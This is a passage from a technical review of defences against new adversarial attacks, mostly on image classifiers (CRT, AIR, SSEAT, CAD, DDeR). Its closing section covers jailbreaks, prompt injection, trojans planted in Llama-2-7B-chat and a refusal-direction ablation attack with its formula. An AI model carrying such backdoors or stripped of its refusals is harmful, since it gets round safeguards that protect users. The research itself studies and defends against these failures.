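Robustness did not improve steadily with each update. The StAdv update with replay and ALR lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 34.00% to 15.36%, because ℓ∞ was still unknown and replay could not protect it. When the developers then learned of ℓ∞, their loss on known attacks, measured as error rate, would have been at least 0.846, compared with at least 0.856 for replay without ALR. At that point, ALR had hardly reduced the δ_unknown that they could promise. It had made a large difference when StAdv was introduced. The loss was then at least 0.979 without ALR and at most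 0.688 with it, given the 31.27% union accuracy over all four attacks.

The network with replay and ALR was almost as robust to ReColor before it was updated on that attack as it was afterward. The update raised accuracy under ReColor by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy under StAdv by 3 points. Union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 35.52% to 34.92%. A developer could have measured accuracy under ReColor first and decided that no update was needed.

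Longer updates help if they include replay. With 25 epochs instead of 10, the final union accuracy rose from 29.44% to 31.21% for replay, from 34.92% to 36.83% for replay with ALR, and from 36.02% to 36.87% for MAX. It fell to 1.92% when the update trained on the new attack alone.

Dai and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the features below the network's last layer instead of in the logits. With replay and λ = 5, this version ended with 37.15% union accuracy after 10-epoch updates, the highest among these methods. Its clean accuracy was 83.94%, compared with 87.62% for the logit version. Their theorem also has a version for these features.

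### Training from scratch on all four attacks

A developer who can wait may prefer to train a new network on every known attack at once. Dai and colleagues compared the final network in the CRT sequence with three networks trained this way, one each using MAX, AVG (the average loss over all attacks) and Random (one randomly drawn attack for each batch).

| Training | Clean | Average of four | Union | Hours |
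| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch, MAX | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, AVG | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| From scratch, Random | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| CRT: replay + ALR | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

CRT has the highest average accuracy, 4.35 points above the best network trained from scratch. MAX has the highest union accuracy because ℓ∞ is the attack that limits both networks, and MAX reaches 41.69% accuracy on it, compared with 36.39% for CRT. CRT is 6 to 11 points more accurate than MAX on each of the other three attacks, which raises its average but helps little against an attacker who can choose ℓ∞.

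None of the networks trained from scratch used ALR, so CRT's higher average might come from the sequence of updates, from ALR, or from both. Dai and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over between well-chosen attacks. Training a network from scratch on all four attacks with ALR would test that explanation.

The initial regularized training took 17.17 of CRT's 26.86 hours, about twice the 8.68 hours that the same training took without ALR. MAX fine-tuning from the unregularized start took 26.75 hours in total, almost the same as CRT with ALR, and its union accuracy was a point higher. Compared with MAX, ALR therefore saved no time over the whole sequence, but it moved work to before the first new attack, when the developers are not in a hurry.

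Using the paper's other figure for the initial training time, 11.15 hours, the CRT total would be about 21 hours. Part of the inconsistency may come from how Dai and colleagues measured training time. For each network trained from scratch, they reported only the time up to its best epoch, so a network that peaked late has a longer reported time. Measured this way, MAX training from scratch took 79 hours on three attacks and 56 hours on four.

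The advantage in response time is clearer. Dai and colleagues said in their conference talk that each update was more than three times as fast as training from scratch. This matches the results for Random, the fastest alternative, which took about 11 to 12 hours at each step, while replay with ALR took roughly 3. The updates were at least six times as fast as MAX training from scratch. The grace period Δt could therefore shrink from half a day or several days to roughly three hours, not counting the time to test the updated network.

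### The penalty in one phase at a time

The main sequence used ALR throughout. To separate its effects, Dai and colleagues ran shorter experiments on ImageNette, each with one initial attack and one new attack. They drew both from the 12 attacks they had used to compare regularizers, giving 144 pairs, and fine-tuned with replay.

One set of experiments applied regularization only during fine-tuning. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs of attacks, by as much as 8.66 points when Kaleidoscope followed StAdv, but it lowered clean accuracy. Accuracy under the new attack tended to rise, while accuracy under the initial attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞. The mixed results on the initial attack weaken the case that ALR prevents forgetting during an update. The gains in union accuracy seem to come largely from learning the new attack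 more thoroughly.

Variation regularization (VR) also helped for some attack pairs, but much less consistently than ALR. The two noise penalties, uniform (UR) and Gaussian (GR) regularization, generally lowered accuracy under both the initial and the new attack.

In the other set of experiments, only the initial training used a penalty. All four penalties could raise union accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, but ALR and VR did so more consistently than the noise penalties. For most pairs of attacks, accuracy rose under both the initial and the new attack. Dai and colleagues think a regularized network has less to learn during the update because it starts with higher accuracy under the new attack. It may then need to change less, which would also explain why it keeps more of its old robustness.

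Unexpectedly, when the initial attack was StAdv, ReColor, Pixel, Elastic, Wood or Kaleidoscope, networks first trained with UR often had higher clean accuracy after fine-tuning than networks first trained without a penalty. ALR left clean accuracy about the same for most attack pairs but lowered it when the initial attack was StAdv.

It is therefore safer for a developer to apply a penalty during initial training than during fine-tuning, because its effect on robustness to earlier attacks is more reliable there and it does not delay the response to a new attack. UR and GR are options that require little compute in that phase, but the developer should switch them off before fine-tuning.

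### Another order and other data sets

Dai and colleagues repeated the sequence on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and tried a second order (ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2) on all three data sets. The table gives the union accuracy over the four attacks at the end of each sequence, with 10-epoch updates. The last column gives the accuracy of the network trained from scratch with MAX.

| Data and first attack | New only | Replay | Replay + ALR | MAX updates | From scratch |
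| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.49% | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15.78% | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 22.55% | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.29% | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 1.42% | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 9.92% | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

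Starting with ℓ∞ gave a higher final union accuracy for every update method on every data set. On CIFAR-10, it raised replay's final union accuracy by 7.8 points, more than adding ALR did in either order. Since ℓ∞ is the hardest of the four attacks for most of these networks, 100 epochs of initial training on it may help more than 10 epochs later. Developers can choose which attack to train on before release, though not the order in which attackers invent new ones. Dai and colleagues call the choice of initial attack an open question.

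Results from the second attack order also confirm that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training each help robustness to the other attack. Without replay, the StAdv and ReColor updates reduced the CIFAR-10 network's ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.44% to 25.27%. Ten epochs of ℓ2 training then raised it to 44.93%, although that update included no ℓ∞ attacks.

ALR's benefit is less general than the main experiment suggests. It added more than five points to replay in two of the six sequences, both starting with ℓ2. It added between 0.1 and 1.4 points in three others, and subtracted 2.5 points in the CIFAR-100 sequence that starts with ℓ2. Differences of about a point may be noise, because the paper's two sets of CIFAR-100 results for training from scratch on the same four attacks differ by 0.4 to 1.0 points in union accuracy.

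Dai and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-100 results to the difficulty of resisting several attacks on this data set. Networks trained on it classify only about 60 to 70% of clean images correctly. In the ℓ2-first sequence, ALR raised union accuracy by about two points after each of the StAdv and ℓ∞ updates. It fell behind after the ReColor update, when accuracy under StAdv was 10.89% with ALR and 19.78% without it.

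MAX updates beat replay with ALR in five of the six sequences, so a developer with enough computing power would usually choose them. Training from scratch with MAX was better still in every sequence except CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ start. Its lead over replay with ALR was largest on ImageNette with the ℓ2 start, at nearly 13 points. Training from scratch took 14.6 hours there, compared with 3.6 hours for the whole CRT sequence, including initial training.

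On ImageNette, when training started with the ℓ∞ attack, later updates changed union accuracy over the four attacks very little. It was 50.32% before any update and 50.55% after three updates with replay. With ALR, it went from 52.92% to 51.95%. Even training on each new attack alone caused almost no net drop in accuracy. Forgetting is therefore not inevitable in these sequences, and an experiment with only this data set and attack order would not have shown the forgetting that occurs in others.

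### Longer sequences and attackers who respond

Three updates are few for a model that stays in service. ALR without replay failed only at the third, and ALR with replay could also fail after more updates. Each 10-epoch update divides a fixed number of batches among all known attacks. With 4 attacks, each gets an average of 2.5 epochs, but with 20 it would get half an epoch. The developer could lengthen the updates, but that would increase Δt. A network of fixed size may also run out of capacity, and Dai and colleagues suggest adding parameters as the list of attacks grows. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) report in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* that existing continual methods, including those that replay old data, still forget earlier defences. They attribute this to fitting very different attacks into shared parameters.

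As in Croce and Hein's experiments, each update also assumes that the developers can run the new attack on all the training data. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* criticises continual adversarial training for assuming abundant adversarial data at each stage, when a real defender may have only a few examples. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker discovers the new attack, the defender needs a monitoring system that can detect and reproduce it before CRT can begin.

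Dai and colleagues fixed the attacks, their order and their strength in advance, so the attackers in the sequence do not react to the updates. Union accuracy covers an attacker who returns to any earlier attack on the list, so it reveals the weakness of networks trained only on the newest attack. It does not cover an attacker who both warps and recolours the same picture, or who makes slightly larger changes than the fixed strength allows.

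An attacker could also search for longer than the 20 steps these experiments used for StAdv and ReColor. In the 2022 experiments, an unregularized network's accuracy under ReColor fell by more than half when the search was ten times as long. The accuracies under StAdv and ReColor are therefore the least certain in the sequence, and they include the 48.23% under StAdv that gave the regularized network its initial advantage.

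## Experiments that use stored examples, distillation or added components against forgetting

Continual robust training limits forgetting by running every earlier attack again at each update. Developers cannot do this if they no longer have the attack program or only ever had pictures that an attacker had altered. Four other methods keep less from earlier training, such as the previous model, a sample of old pictures or a summary of their features. In their designers' experiments, all four kept more accuracy on earlier attacks than plain sequential training. But the highest accuracies come from tests where the attack probably did not target the finished defence, and such attacks are much easier to resist.

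### Agreement with the previous model

*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) proposes Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), which stores no images from earlier attacks. AIR uses distillation, training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an old one, on images made from the current training batch. Images altered by the old and new attacks both lie close to the same clean images, so Zhou and Hua expect that if the two models' outputs match around the images altered by the new attack, they will also match on those altered by the old attacks.

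For each batch X of pictures altered by the new attack, AIR works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary adversarial training loss on X, written L_AT.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each picture, then randomly rotate, crop, flip or partly erase it. This breaks up the attack's pattern but leaves the subject recognisable.
3. Blend each picture with another from the batch, giving α · X + (1 − α) · X_shuffled, with α drawn between 0.3 and 0.7.
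4. Compute the KL divergence between the old and new models' class probabilities on the noisy pictures (L_IR) and on the blended ones (L_AR).
5. Compute the KL divergence between the new model's own outputs on X and on the noisy pictures (L_reg).

The new model then minimizes

L_AT + λ_SD · (L_IR + L_AR) + λ_reg · L_reg

where the two λ values set the strength of the added terms. Suppose the old model gives a blend of a cat and a dog probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for everything else, while the new model gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.10, and training reduces it by moving the new model's output towards the old one's.

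AIR uses the old model's output on the blend itself. Averaging the model's outputs on the two original pictures is more common, but Zhou and Hua found that this sometimes made training collapse.

### Results with PGD and FGSM

Zhou and Hua trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with two attacks in turn. The attacks were ten-step PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), both limited to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Joint training, which uses both attacks at once, is the reference. The table gives the accuracy under each attack at the end of the sequence.

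| Training | PGD first: PGD | PGD first: FGSM | FGSM first: FGSM | FGSM first: PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 17.14% | 60.24% | 34.90% | 35.21% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 24.44% | 45.18% | 48.63% | 40.53% |
| Last layers only | 42.51% | 44.54% | 52.85% | 24.88% |
| AIR | 43.00% | 52.26% | 53.39% | 44.12% |
| Joint | 42.56% | 49.81% | 49.81% | 42.56% |

After training against PGD and then FGSM, AIR kept 43.00% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.14% for plain training. It beat joint training by less than half a percentage point. Zhou and Hua note that AIR's performance can fluctuate, so this difference is too small to show that AIR is better.

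Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard method against forgetting in continual learning, the field that studies models trained on a series of tasks. It penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task:

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old model's predictions are to parameter i. With λ = 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.1. In this experiment, EWC preserved little of the PGD robustness and lowered accuracy under FGSM by 15 points compared with plain training.

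Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, combined EWC with a defence that penalizes large input gradients. The combination kept about as much clean accuracy on earlier tasks as training with no protection against forgetting. They suggest that the two penalties push the parameters in conflicting directions. In their experiments, and in those of *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues), new tasks or classes arrive while the attack stays fixed. Methods for that problem have to learn new labels, whereas the models in this section keep the same labels and face new attacks.

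Training only the last layers, with the rest of the network frozen, did almost as well as AIR at preserving PGD robustness. When the weaker attack came first and PGD second, this method reached only 24.88% accuracy under PGD, because the features learned from the weaker attack were not robust enough for the stronger one.

### Two searches of the same ball

FGSM and PGD search the same ℓ∞ ball in these experiments, so the threat model never changes. PGD training already covers any image that FGSM produces, so developers of a PGD-trained network have little reason to train it on FGSM afterwards.

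Training with plain FGSM after PGD can severely reduce robustness. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Supplementary Material for “Defense without Forgetting”*, also tested the networks with AutoAttack, a more thorough attack. The network trained this way classified only 0.17% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, although it still classified 60.24% correctly under FGSM. It had learned to resist FGSM's single step instead of the whole threat model, much like the network in the 2022 experiments that resisted only a short ReColor search.

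AIR prevented most of this damage and kept 29.33% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the network trained only on PGD had 34.71%, so the FGSM update still weakened the network even with AIR. The experiment shows that AIR can protect a network from a bad update, but it provides little evidence about adapting to a new threat model.

Developers are more likely to fine-tune on clean images, which causes similar damage. A model trained with PGD and then on clean images had an accuracy of 15.19% under PGD and 0.08% under AutoAttack. With AIR, accuracy was 41.21% under PGD and 29.28% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 77.02%, about 4.4 points higher than with joint training.

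The plain baseline may also have forgotten more than necessary because of a high learning rate. Zhou and Hua report a rate of 0.1, 100 times the rate Dai and colleagues used for their updates.

Another experiment changed the size of the PGD perturbation from 80/255 to 8/255. Afterwards, accuracy at the larger size was 10.89% with plain training and 29.09% with AIR. The tenfold difference in size makes these different threat models. However, the paper's usual setting of ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255 from its starting point. If Zhou and Hua kept that setting, the attack searched only a small part of the 80/255 ball.

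### Patches and other norms

The supplement also covers pairs of attacks from clearly different threat models. The table shows accuracy under the first attack after the network has trained on the second. The patch attack alters one region of the image.

| First attack | Second attack | Plain | AIR | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 PGD | ℓ∞ PGD | 64.41% | 79.44% | 78.39% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ2 PGD | 21.88% | 40.11% | 44.84% |
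| FGSM | Patch | 21.31% | 40.75% | 43.83% |
| Patch | FGSM | 17.19% | 30.46% | 57.76% |

AIR reduced forgetting in all four cases, which is better evidence for the method than the FGSM and PGD results. In the last row, though, it scored 27 points lower than joint training. Noisy and blended FGSM images contain no patches, so agreement with the old model on them may reveal little about how that model handles a patch. Wang, Wang and Qian, who designed defense routing, similarly argue that AIR may fail when the attacks differ greatly.

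AIR shows the same weakness over a longer sequence. *SHIELD* (2025) criticises the AIR evaluation for using only two or three attacks, but AIR's supplement includes one five-stage sequence, run in both directions. When the order was PGD, FGSM, patch, AutoAttack and clean images, AIR ended with 68.28% accuracy under the patch attack, above the 61.24% from joint training. In the reverse order, where FGSM and PGD came after the patch attack, AIR's final accuracy under the patch attack was 48.32%.

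Zhou and Hua define the problem by assuming that the attack's identity is known in both training and testing. A real attacker would not provide it, and a developer who knew it could keep one model per attack and switch between them. AIR's losses do not use the identity, and one classifier handles every attack, so the results may well hold without this assumption.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box tests

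In a white-box test, the attacker knows the whole defence, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, and a black-box attacker has no access to its internals. Black-box attackers often alter pictures to fool a substitute network and hope that the same pictures also fool the real one.

Zhou and Hua's supplement shows how much measured accuracy depends on which network an attack targets. They trained a network with PGD and then with AutoAttack images computed in advance against a separate ResNet-18. With AIR, the final network had 44.97% accuracy under PGD aimed at the network itself and 75.20% on the AutoAttack images. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, but accuracy was higher here because its images targeted the ResNet-18 instead of the network being tested.

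A defence with 80% accuracy in a grey-box test is not necessarily more robust than one with 45% in a white-box test, because the attackers in the two tests have different knowledge.

### A buffer of old pictures

*Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces SSEAT, a method that stores old images as well as the previous model. SSEAT starts from a network trained on clean images and then trains on one attack at a time. The main experiments use 1,000 altered CIFAR-10 training images per attack, 100 from each class, and a buffer that holds 1,000 old images.

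SSEAT chooses what to store by measuring how stable the network's answer is:

1. Make several copies of each picture with random changes to its colours or shape, or with parts cut out.
2. Count how many copies the network assigns to the most common class. If seven copies out of ten are "cat", the uncertainty is 0.3.
3. Sort all pictures by uncertainty, combining the current buffer with the new attack's pictures.
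4. Keep pictures at regular intervals along this list, so that the buffer contains both easy and difficult examples.

When the method has 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures, it keeps every second one. If it keeps pictures from each attack at the same rate, an attack will have about 500 pictures in the buffer after its own stage, 250 one stage later, and about 31 four stages after its own. In a long sequence of attacks, the oldest ones therefore take up very little of a fixed-size buffer.

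When training on the buffer, SSEAT adds a distillation penalty. It gives the old and new models differently altered versions of the same picture and penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outputs, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A ResNet-18 had the following accuracies at the end of the sequence:

| CIFAR-10 training | FGSM | PGD | SIM | DIM | VNIM | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
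| PGD only | 71.61% | 78.04% | 60.56% | 70.38% | 69.46% | 83.01% |
| One attack after another | 68.21% | 72.49% | 73.12% | 71.18% | 73.35% | 60.52% |
| SSEAT | 74.86% | 78.35% | 76.79% | 74.10% | 77.92% | 81.92% |

SIM, DIM and VNIM are gradient attacks designed to fool networks other than the one they target. The largest gain over plain sequential training is 21 points in clean accuracy, compared with three to seven points in accuracy under attack. Most of the forgetting in this experiment was therefore on clean images, some of which the buffer had kept from the first stage.

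All these attacks are black-box, and the accuracies are far higher than in white-box tests. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in this table has 78.04% accuracy under PGD, but the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein fine-tuned had 48.1% when they attacked it directly at the same attack size. Increasing the attack size from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered SSEAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 78.4% to 76.7%, so the attack probably found very few of the network's weak points.

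In another test, Wang, Ye and colleagues increased the amount of training data per stage. Accuracy under PGD rose to 92.13%, while clean accuracy was 78.80%. A thorough attack on this network could not leave accuracy higher than it is on clean pictures, because an attacker can always leave a picture unaltered. The network may have learned to recognise patterns in the attacks' changes that reveal the correct class. That would help against copies of those attacks but not against an attacker who computes new changes for this network.

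### New outputs for each attack

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, CAD, for developers who have only a few captured pictures. The description and results here are from the paper's 2025 version. CAD leaves the original classifier (the target model) unchanged and places a second network, the defence model, beside it. The defence model first trains on a full set of PGD pictures.

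The defence model then gains a set of outputs for each new attack. CIFAR-10 numbers its ten classes from 0 to 9, and "cat" is class 3. A cat altered by the first attack added after PGD gets the label 13, and one altered by the second gets 23. The final answer is the remainder after division by ten, so 3, 13 and 23 all mean "cat", and the system can get the class right even if it misidentifies the attack.

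An update works as follows:

1. Collect ten labelled pictures per class from the new attack, which is 100 pictures on CIFAR-10. Security staff or users of the model supply them.
2. Freeze the layers that compute features.
3. Train only the new outputs for four epochs, using the new pictures and the stored prototypes of earlier attacks.
4. Average the features of the ten pictures in each class and store this average as the class's prototype for the new attack.

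For example, the prototypes prevent a new output for "dog" from scoring higher than the old output for "cat" on a previously learned cat. After nine attacks on CIFAR-10, CAD stores 90 prototypes. Each has 640 features when the network is a WideResNet-28-10, so together they contain about as many numbers as 19 CIFAR-10 pictures.

During its initial training, CAD also reserves space among the features for future attacks, so developers must decide in advance how many attacks to allow for. A small four-layer network called the weight estimator computes from each picture how much weight to give the target model and the defence model.

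Wang, Liu and colleagues tested CAD on CIFAR-10 with a sequence of nine attacks from the ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 threat models. Average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% at the end. The best rival method ended at 75.3% and EWC at 22.2%. A version of CAD with plentiful data and a separate defence model for every attack ended at 95.2%, so limiting the data and memory lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

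CAD had 82% to 84% accuracy under nine ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the target model alone. These attacks are closely related, so adapting to one probably helps with the others. In a CIFAR-10 test, the defence model's accuracy under four such attacks was 71% to 73% after training only on PGD, and 76% to 78% after adapting to four others.

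These tests use a grey-box attacker, which knows the target model's design and training data but not that a defence exists. It therefore computes its changes against the target model alone. This setting suits CAD well because CAD never changes the target model, so the captured images do not become outdated.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used black-box attacks to test the adversarially trained networks in their comparison, because those networks have no separate target model. The best of them, MeanSparse, had 69.4% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet-100, compared with 83.7% for CAD. This supports using CAD against attackers who copy published attacks and know nothing about the defence, but it does not show that CAD is more robust than adversarial training against attackers who know about the defence.

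### Choosing among specialised experts

AIR and SSEAT use one set of parameters for every attack. To avoid this, Wang, Wang and Qian designed Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing (DDeR), which gives each attack its own path through the network. DDeR adds small trainable modules called experts to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and keeps CLIP's parameters frozen.

At test time, a picture passes through two choices:

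1. A "sentinel" network compares the picture's features with a learned text description of each known attack and selects the router for the closest match.
2. That router scores the experts, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights. With k = 2, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the first two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and switch off the others.

DDeR therefore does not need to know the attack type in advance. Each new attack adds a single-layer router, while all attacks share the experts. To limit forgetting in the experts, DDeR saves the parameters of the most active ones and, after the next round of training, averages them equally with the new parameters.

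The sentinel also has to learn to distinguish new attacks from old ones without stored pictures. For each old attack, DDeR keeps only the mean μ and covariance Σ of the picture features. It then generates artificial features

f = μ + L · z

where z is random Gaussian noise and L is a matrix with L · Lᵀ = Σ. These features have the same average and spread as the old ones, but the developer needs no old pictures to produce them. DDeR still trains on altered versions of the training set for each new attack, so it reduces storage but not the data needed for an update.

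On ImageNet, Wang, Wang and Qian trained on five attacks in sequence:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training | 46.71% | 37.44% | 38.08% | 37.66% | 38.97% | 60.12% |
| SSEAT | 56.84% | 57.36% | 58.75% | 59.41% | 59.07% | 61.01% |
| DDeR | 68.56% | 67.38% | 68.53% | 68.49% | 69.79% | 70.34% |

The sentinel seems to be the part of DDeR that matters most. Plain sequential training had 49.73% accuracy under PGD. Adding experts and routers raised this to 55.93%, adding the sentinel raised it to 64.63%, and adding the artificial features raised it to 67.38%. DDeR trains only about 58,000 parameters, compared with at least 82 million for the other methods.

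Wang, Wang and Qian do not say which network they used to compute the test attacks, and the results do not look like those of a white-box test. DDeR's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is less than two points below its clean accuracy. Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained vision transformer had 41.7% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks half that size.

DDeR's advantage was much smaller in another experiment from the same paper, where the sequence consisted of four PGD attacks with different sizes and numbers of steps. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, DDeR had 55.78% accuracy and PGD adversarial training had 52.31%, a difference of about 3.5 points, compared with 30 points under PGD in the five-attack experiment. At 16/255, DDeR's accuracy fell to 27.66%, which is closer to what one would expect from attacks aimed at the network itself.

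A third sequence moves from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 and ℓ1, so it tests real changes of threat model. Wang, Wang and Qian report accuracies of 58.33%, 42.75% and 38.21% under the three attacks, and a union accuracy of 38.21%. Union accuracy equals ℓ1 accuracy for all seven methods in the comparison. Wang, Wang and Qian therefore probably took the lowest of the three accuracies instead of counting the images classified correctly under every attack, so the true union accuracy could be lower.

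The stated attack sizes also raise doubts, because all seven methods have higher accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which should be more harmful than the ℓ2 attack. The sizes are the usual CIFAR-10 limits, but on images as large as ImageNet's, they allow the ℓ∞ attack to make far larger changes than the ℓ2 attack, even in ℓ2 distance.

Some of DDeR's advantage may come from CLIP's earlier training on other data. The same group's 2026 replay method, described in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, learns from a few examples of each attack and replaces the single mean and covariance with a mixture of several. According to *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026), this mixture matches real adversarial features better, and the new method still beats SSEAT when both start from the same pre-trained model. That comparison does not show how much CLIP contributed to DDeR.

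### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Among the four methods, AIR's AutoAttack results come closest to an adaptive evaluation, because AIR leaves a single ordinary network that a gradient attack can target directly. CAD and DDeR have extra components that an adaptive attacker could exploit.

CAD's weight estimator is an obvious target for an adaptive attacker. Without it, CAD's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 95.8% to 55.9%, because the defence model alone handles clean images badly. The target model, however, has almost no accuracy under most of the tested attacks. An attacker could search for a change that fools the target model and also makes the estimator treat the image as clean, so that CAD relies on the target model. Including the estimator in the gradient computation would let PGD search for both effects at once.

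An attacker could similarly try to make DDeR's sentinel select a router suited to a different attack. This might do little harm because the routers share their experts, but accuracy on pictures that went through the intended router does not measure that harm.

Such attacks may fail, but CAD's grey-box results don't measure how often they would succeed. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than had been published for nearly every defence they tested, which is a reason for caution. Before relying on CAD or DDeR against informed attackers, developers would need to attack the complete system after each update, with gradients passing through the estimator or sentinel as well as the classifier.

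## Experiments on language models and malware detectors that face new attacks

Researchers can specify exactly which alterations an attacker may make to an image, for example by allowing any picture within a fixed distance of the original. Text and computer programs have no agreed measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but a request can be completely reworded without changing its meaning. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding a large block of unused data may not affect what it does. Researchers therefore usually describe a new attack on a language model or a malware detector in words, as a new family of prompts or program edits.

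A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to help with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or harmful requests on which an attack works.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives something close to a formal threat model for text. For a harmful request, the set of allowed attacks contains every rewritten prompt that keeps the original intent, as judged by a separate language model. PGD can project an image back into an ℓp ball after each step, but no similar calculation moves a prompt back into this set.

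A malware detector's threat model is the set of edits an attacker can make while keeping the program harmful and working. An attacker who learns a new kind of edit can still use the old ones, so the new threat model contains the one used in training and never lowers the detector's worst-case loss. The 2022 theory uses "unforeseen" in this strict sense. Suppose an attacker can hide 10 of 100 malicious programs by padding them with unused data, and 25 by rewriting their code, with 5 programs in both groups. An attacker who can do both hides at least 30, and may hide more by combining the edits on one program.

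Malware detectors also face a changing mix of programs, and security researchers have continually retrained them to keep up with new Android malware. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found a similar drift in jailbreaks and also used continual retraining.

### Training on altered activations

A developer who has never seen a new attack has no examples of it to train on. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore altered the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Latent adversarial training (LAT) minimizes

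Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here f computes the activations of one hidden layer, and g computes the output from them. Ordinary adversarial training adds the change δᵢ to the input xᵢ.

If an unforeseen attack moves the activations by at most ε, the resulting activations lie inside the set searched during LAT, however the attack changed the input. But the developer cannot know in advance how far an unknown attack will move them. ε also has no fixed meaning, because a network could double its activations in f and halve them in g, which would halve the effect of a change of size ε. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ε is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. The search can also reach activations that no real input produces, so some of the training may address failures that cannot occur.

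Researchers tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on three tasks. In each, they first planted trojans in the network, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They then fine-tuned the network on clean data using either LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. For text, ordinary adversarial training altered the numbers that represent each word, because a gradient cannot change the word itself by a small amount.

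LAT helped most on images. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one epoch and tested it under 18 attacks from the expanded ImageNet-UA paper, leaving out FGSM and PGD. LAT produced every point on the curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, and it improved the area under the curve by 68% more than adversarial training did. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage on adversarial examples written by people was only 1.1%. For the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed trojans better than adversarial training with one fine-tuning data set and worse with another.

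Some training made unseen failures worse. Most checkpoints from most runs of ℓp adversarial training were less robust to the 18 image attacks than the network before training, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues had found that ℓ∞ training raised average accuracy on such attacks. The short fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, since Croce and Hein found that a few epochs work poorly on a network without prior robustness. In the language model, some settings of all three methods strengthened a trojan that they should have removed. Random changes had this effect too, so the adversarial search cannot be the only cause.

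LAT's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. If they measured robustness on the held-out attacks, a developer without those attacks could not choose the layer this way, and LAT's advantage would be smaller in practice.

They did not test jailbreaks. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied an attack on Llama-2-7B-chat that requires access to the model's activations. The attacker compares the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, takes the direction r between them, scaled to length 1, and removes that component:

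x′ = x − (r · x) r

The table shows how often each model still refused harmful requests after its own refusal direction was removed. The last column shows what share of the variation between activations on harmful and harmless requests lies in its two main components.

| Training | Refusal rate after the attack | Two main components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training | 20.4% | 54% |
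| Adversarial training on word representations | 38.1% | 49% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 74% |

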